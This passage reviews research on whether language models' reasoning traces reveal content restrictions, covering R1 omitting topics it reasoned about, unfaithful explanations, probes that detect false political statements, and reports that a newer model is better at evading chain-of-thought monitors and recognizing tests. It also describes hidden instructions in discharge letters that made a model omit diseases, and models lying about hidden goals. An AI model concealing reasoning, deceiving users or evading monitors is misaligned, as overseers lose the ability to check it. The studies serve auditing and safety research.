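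The GPT-OSS-20B trace that Yamaguchi and colleagues print includes the content of the rule as well as its name. The model wrote that the policy disallows advice that facilitates non-violent wrongdoing, "including manufacturing of harmful weapons", and then that fentanyl is a drug. The policy wording doesn't quite fit the request. The model presumably reconstructed it from training, perhaps imperfectly.

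Unlike a bare apology, a trace like this shows which category the model put the request in. If a model refused a chemistry teacher's question and cited a weapons policy in its trace, a developer would know roughly where to look for the mistake. But the trace can misstate the policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can include hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the company's standard safety policies.

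OpenAI also reports that it put no direct optimization pressure on the traces of either GPT-OSS model, because this could teach models to hide their thinking while still misbehaving. This presumably refers to reinforcement learning, since the fine-tuning step of deliberative alignment does train a model to write traces that cite policy. A citation therefore shows that the model learned to write about policy when a request looks harmful. A single trace can't show how often the model does this or how often the cited rule determines its response, and there seems to be no published count of either.

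Models can also cite a policy without showing their reasoning. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) sorted the reasons models gave users for refusing in tests on texts taken mostly from Wikipedia. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 in 5.2%. GPT-5 cited content policy much more often, while DeepSeek's model did so only in a few cases related to self-harm and bullying. The stated reasons may not be what caused the refusals.

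No published trace from a Chinese model seems to cite a content rule as explicitly as GPT-OSS-20B's does. The closest examples are the R1 traces about the One-China principle quoted in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*. These traces include a position to promote but no rule about what to withhold. Developers may have trained these models on example answers instead of a written policy, in which case the models would have no rule to cite.

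The answers don't reveal a rule either. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) includes a response from Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The response states that the government encourages a healthy and positive internet environment and that public discourse in China remains vibrant. A reader could take this for the model's honest assessment. The researchers' judge model scored only final answers, so the study doesn't show what Qwen had written in its reasoning traces.

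However, there is evidence of a distinct political restriction inside the network. When researchers pushed the model's activations away from political refusal, it refused almost no political questions but still refused harmful requests on a jailbreak benchmark. So a model can have a separate restriction on politics even if it never mentions one.

### Topics that disappear between the trace and the answer

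In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara looked for content that R1 included in its reasoning but not in its answer. They took 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive, each linked to at least one article that Chinese authorities had suppressed. In February and March 2025 they sent each topic to R1 through DeepSeek's own service, asking in Chinese for a comment on "this social issue in China". For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as global warming and the 9/11 attacks.

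Only 12 of the 646 topics got no reply at all. Four led to an error message, "Content Exists Risk", and eight to an empty response. For every other topic, R1 wrote a trace that included at least one of the topic's words. The researchers then calculated a relevance score:

$$\text{relevance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of topic words in the answer}}{\text{number of topic words in the trace}}$$

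For example, if a topic has four words and R1 uses all four in its reasoning but only one in its answer, the score is 25. The score was zero for 72 topics (11.1%), because R1 used the topic's words in its reasoning but none of them in its answer. These cases mostly involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. They were most common for topics about legal institutions, politics and history, and none were about technology or the environment.

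In these cases, the answer alone might look like a misunderstanding, but the trace shows that R1 had recognized the topic. It doesn't show why the topic is missing from the answer.

The score is also a crude measure of censorship. One topic was the single word "VPN", so its score could only be 0 or 100, and an answer that discussed the technology under a Chinese name would score 0. An answer could score 100 by repeating a topic's name and then reciting the official position, although Naseh and colleagues would have counted it as censored. The 72 cases may therefore include some relevant answers and leave out many slanted ones.

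None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero, but this would happen about one time in ten even if each had the same 11.1% chance of scoring zero. The full range of scores is stronger evidence. Sensitive topics scored lower than comparison topics, both for specific events (p = 0.001) and for general issues (p = 0.029).

Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have answered without suppression. They gave each reasoning trace to DeepSeek's chat model V3 as a new prompt, treated V3's output as the expected answer, and compared its words with those in R1's real answer. On general issues, R1 used "government" less often than V3 for 77 topics and more often for 29. It used "innovation", a word common in the official *People's Daily*, less often for 17 topics and more often for 49. The researchers see this as evidence that R1 avoids words about state power and adds some propaganda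 language.

This comparison is much less reliable than the one between R1's own trace and answer, because V3 is a different model and its output doesn't show what R1 was about to write. V3 also received only the trace, and may have reviewed it instead of answering the original question. The words most often found only in V3's output include "comment", "dimension", "objective" and, for specific events, "suggestion" and "improve". We would expect these words in feedback on a draft.

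It also isn't certain that R1 itself dropped the topics, because the error messages show that some kind of filter was active on DeepSeek's service. Sending the same requests to a downloaded copy of R1 would show how many of the 72 omissions come from the model.

### Why R1 reasoned in this study but not in another

Naseh and colleagues used the same archive and found that R1 left its trace empty on the questions it censored. Their main results were for R1 itself, and they found almost no censorship in the distilled models. This rules out Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that this earlier study found more censorship because it had tested distilled models with stricter moderation.

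Language doesn't explain much either, because R1 censored Naseh and colleagues' questions almost as often in Chinese as in English.

The form of the prompts is a more likely cause. Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 had censored. Qiu and colleagues kept every topic, including mild ones about technology or culture, and their requests consisted of a general instruction and a short label. R1's stock answers seem tied to direct questions, so a request to comment on a label may often have failed to trigger one.

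The hosting may matter too. If DeepSeek's own service started each trace with the line break that the company recommends, R1 would have had to write something before giving a stock answer. That could produce a relevant trace followed by an evasive answer. Running both sets of prompts on DeepSeek's service and on a downloaded copy would separate these explanations. Until then, an auditor can't assume that R1's traces on political topics are always empty or usually informative.

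### Traces with no sign of a restriction

Even a long trace can omit the restriction that shaped the answer. An outsider then needs other evidence that the model is withholding something.

Casademunt and colleagues tested whether context changes a model's answers by putting 16 general-knowledge questions with truthful answers into the conversation before asking about a censored topic. MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and the May 2025 version of R1 then gave much more honest answers. R1 often wrote in its trace that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, and the researchers think this influenced its decision to answer.

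R1's trace seems to reveal when a restriction applies, but its explanation may be incomplete. In tests of the method on the smaller Qwen3 models, honesty also improved notably after ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness. Filling the context with earlier conversation may be enough to weaken the restriction, whatever reason R1 gives.

Another method is to translate a model's internal activations into words. *What the model knows but does not say* tested this on Gemma-3-27B, a chat model that writes no reasoning trace. Instructions hidden in hospital discharge letters led the model to leave out diseases and write only reassuring summaries. A judge that read the summaries detected the manipulation in 2 of 50 cases. When it read descriptions of the model's activations instead, it detected the manipulation in 49 cases and raised a false alarm on only 1 of 50 untouched letters.

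An instruction to withhold something can therefore leave clear signs inside a network even when the output looks normal. The method was much less successful on a different attack, in which the model covertly recommended a drug. In the hardest text version of that attack, the judge caught only 7 of 50 cases from the activations and none from the answers. The translating model may also add its own knowledge to the description. These instructions were in the prompt, so the result may not apply to restrictions learned in training.

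### How often models mention what influenced them

Even when a trace includes a reason, that reason may not be the real one. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models describe what influences their answers. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D", and looked at cases where the cue made the model switch its answer. R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's chat model. Across seven types of cue, the three reasoning models tested did this much more reliably than any of the chat models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

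Suppose a restriction affects 50 of 100 answers, and a model never mentions it when it has no effect. At R1's rate, the model would mention the restriction in about 30 of the 50 affected cases. The other 70 or so traces wouldn't mention it, but it would have shaped 29% of those answers. At the chat model's rate, the figure would be 48%, so an auditor could infer almost nothing from the absence of a mention. Reasoning models do better, but a trace that doesn't mention a restriction is still weak evidence that none affected the answer.

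Models could mention content restrictions at very different rates from cues. A model can refer to a cue because it is a sentence in the prompt, but a restriction is stored in the weights, and a model may follow it without being able to describe it. Researchers can also remove a cue and check whether the answer changes, but to remove a trained restriction they must alter the network. Developers have little reason to discourage a model from mentioning a Stanford professor, but they may well train it to avoid discussing a political topic. Chua and Evans caution that their tasks are artificial and that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness.

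Chua and Evans also ran an experiment suggesting that training with reward models makes responses less faithful. This may matter for R1, because DeepSeek's safety reward model scored the trace together with the answer. If the effect applies to R1, its traces could be least reliable on harmful requests, where the training rewarded reasoning that looked safe. Chua and Evans didn't test this.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model can discuss a rule at length when the outcome is already fixed. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome was already fixed for most of the apparent changes of mind in the traces they studied. Cue tests miss this error because they count only influences the model failed to mention.

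### Detecting falsehoods without reading the trace

Probes can check an answer without relying on what the model writes about it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. In most of the 163,016 training conversations, the text itself made clear whether the last statement was true. For example, an assistant might give a deceptive answer and then claim it had answered accurately.

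Researchers tested the probes on political censorship using Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions and six models developed in China. A judge model rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, from 0 to 100. They kept answers that scored above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as truthful. On every model except the smallest, all four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

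This is strong evidence that the models' activations distinguish their false political statements from true ones. It fits Casademunt and colleagues' finding that the Qwen3 models still know many of the facts they suppress. But dropping every answer that scored from 10 to 90 made the task easier, and those answers probably include many of the mixed and evasive ones that would be hardest to judge in practice.

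The probes also can't detect every kind of censorship. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed them to find false statements and excluded statements that are true but misleading. If R1 answered a question about a protest with accurate remarks on economic growth, it would withhold information without saying anything false.

The results don't show that the models' reasoning concealed the falsehoods either. The judge saw only the answers, so some of the traces may have openly discussed what to leave out. Another of the study's tests, on models that had learned to deny a hidden goal, has the same problem. A probe could distinguish a false denial from the same denial given truthfully by another model, with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the model's reasoning, then removed that reasoning before applying the probe. The result shows that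 a probe can work without a trace, but not that it catches lies the trace conceals.

In a third test, similar to Chua and Evans' use of cues, leaving the reasoning in place made the probes more accurate on both models tested. The traces, or the activations that go with them, apparently contained extra information about whether an answer was honest. To test political restrictions directly, researchers could select false answers whose traces contain no hint of the falsehood and check whether the probe still identifies them.

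### Models that can evade monitoring

The reasoning traces of the newest models may be less dependable. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI reports that in some tests the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and expects that such monitoring will soon have little value in the cases where it matters most. He accepts that monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

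The evidence so far is mainly about what a model can do when told to hide its reasoning. In its safety overview of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that its findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that the model concealed reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. GPT-6 Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

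These tests weren't about content restrictions, but the limit to tasks that need little reasoning isn't very reassuring here, because recognizing a plain request for burglary advice takes almost no reasoning. A model could probably decide how to respond to such a request without writing anything revealing. Working out a harmful aim from scattered fragments takes more reasoning, so the trace is more likely to be informative.

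GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. A model that recognizes a test might cite its policies more carefully there than in ordinary use, so traces collected during audits may not be typical. A developer that decides not to train on the content of traces may still do so by accident. Hollinsworth and colleagues note several incidents in which developers of leading models accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought during training.

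### Hidden and summarized reasoning

Outsiders usually can't read the raw traces of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and any summary shown to users may omit the parts that would reveal a restriction. If GPT-OSS-20B's trace about the fentanyl laboratory were summarized as "The request is unsafe, so I will decline", readers wouldn't see the name of the policy, the recited rule or the sign that the model may have remembered the rule imperfectly.

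Anyone can read GPT-OSS's reasoning traces by downloading the model, but OpenAI advises developers to filter, moderate or summarize the traces before showing them to users. This is sensible because a raw trace can contain harmful instructions or invented policy. However, a person using an app built on an open model may then see no more of the reasoning than a user of a closed one.

Researchers can get around this by running open models themselves, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did to obtain their traces. They can't run GPT-6.2 Astra themselves, so they depend on what OpenAI chooses to measure and publish to learn how often that model cites a policy or omits from its answer something that appeared in its reasoning.
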